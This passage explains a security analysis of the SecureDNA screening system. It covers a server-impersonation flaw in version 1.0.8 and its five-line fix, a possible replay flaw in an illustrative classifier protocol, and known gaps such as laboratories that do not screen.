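Those limits were also weaker than the designers intended. Version 1.0.8 let a laboratory confirm a server's identity but not the reverse, so a corrupt key server could pose as a laboratory that had connected to it and make queries in that laboratory's name. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration of this attack. Their fix, which took about five lines of code in version 1.1.0, includes both parties' credentials and the session's identifier in the signed messages. They rate the risk as low, partly because SecureDNA's staff monitor the queries.

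Sherman and colleagues found these weaknesses in how SecureDNA's messages fit together, even though its cryptography already had rigorous proofs. The illustration could have similar flaws. For example, if the classifier's statement in step 3 omitted the request number and the classifier version, the host could reuse a "safe" score from an older version after the company had corrected the error behind it. Sherman and colleagues used a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run, including with an attacker. The ten steps would need the same analysis before anyone relied on them.

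Sherman and colleagues note that a customer can also avoid SecureDNA by ordering from a laboratory that doesn't screen or by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. In the long term, the foundation plans to press for laws that make screening mandatory for all DNA orders.
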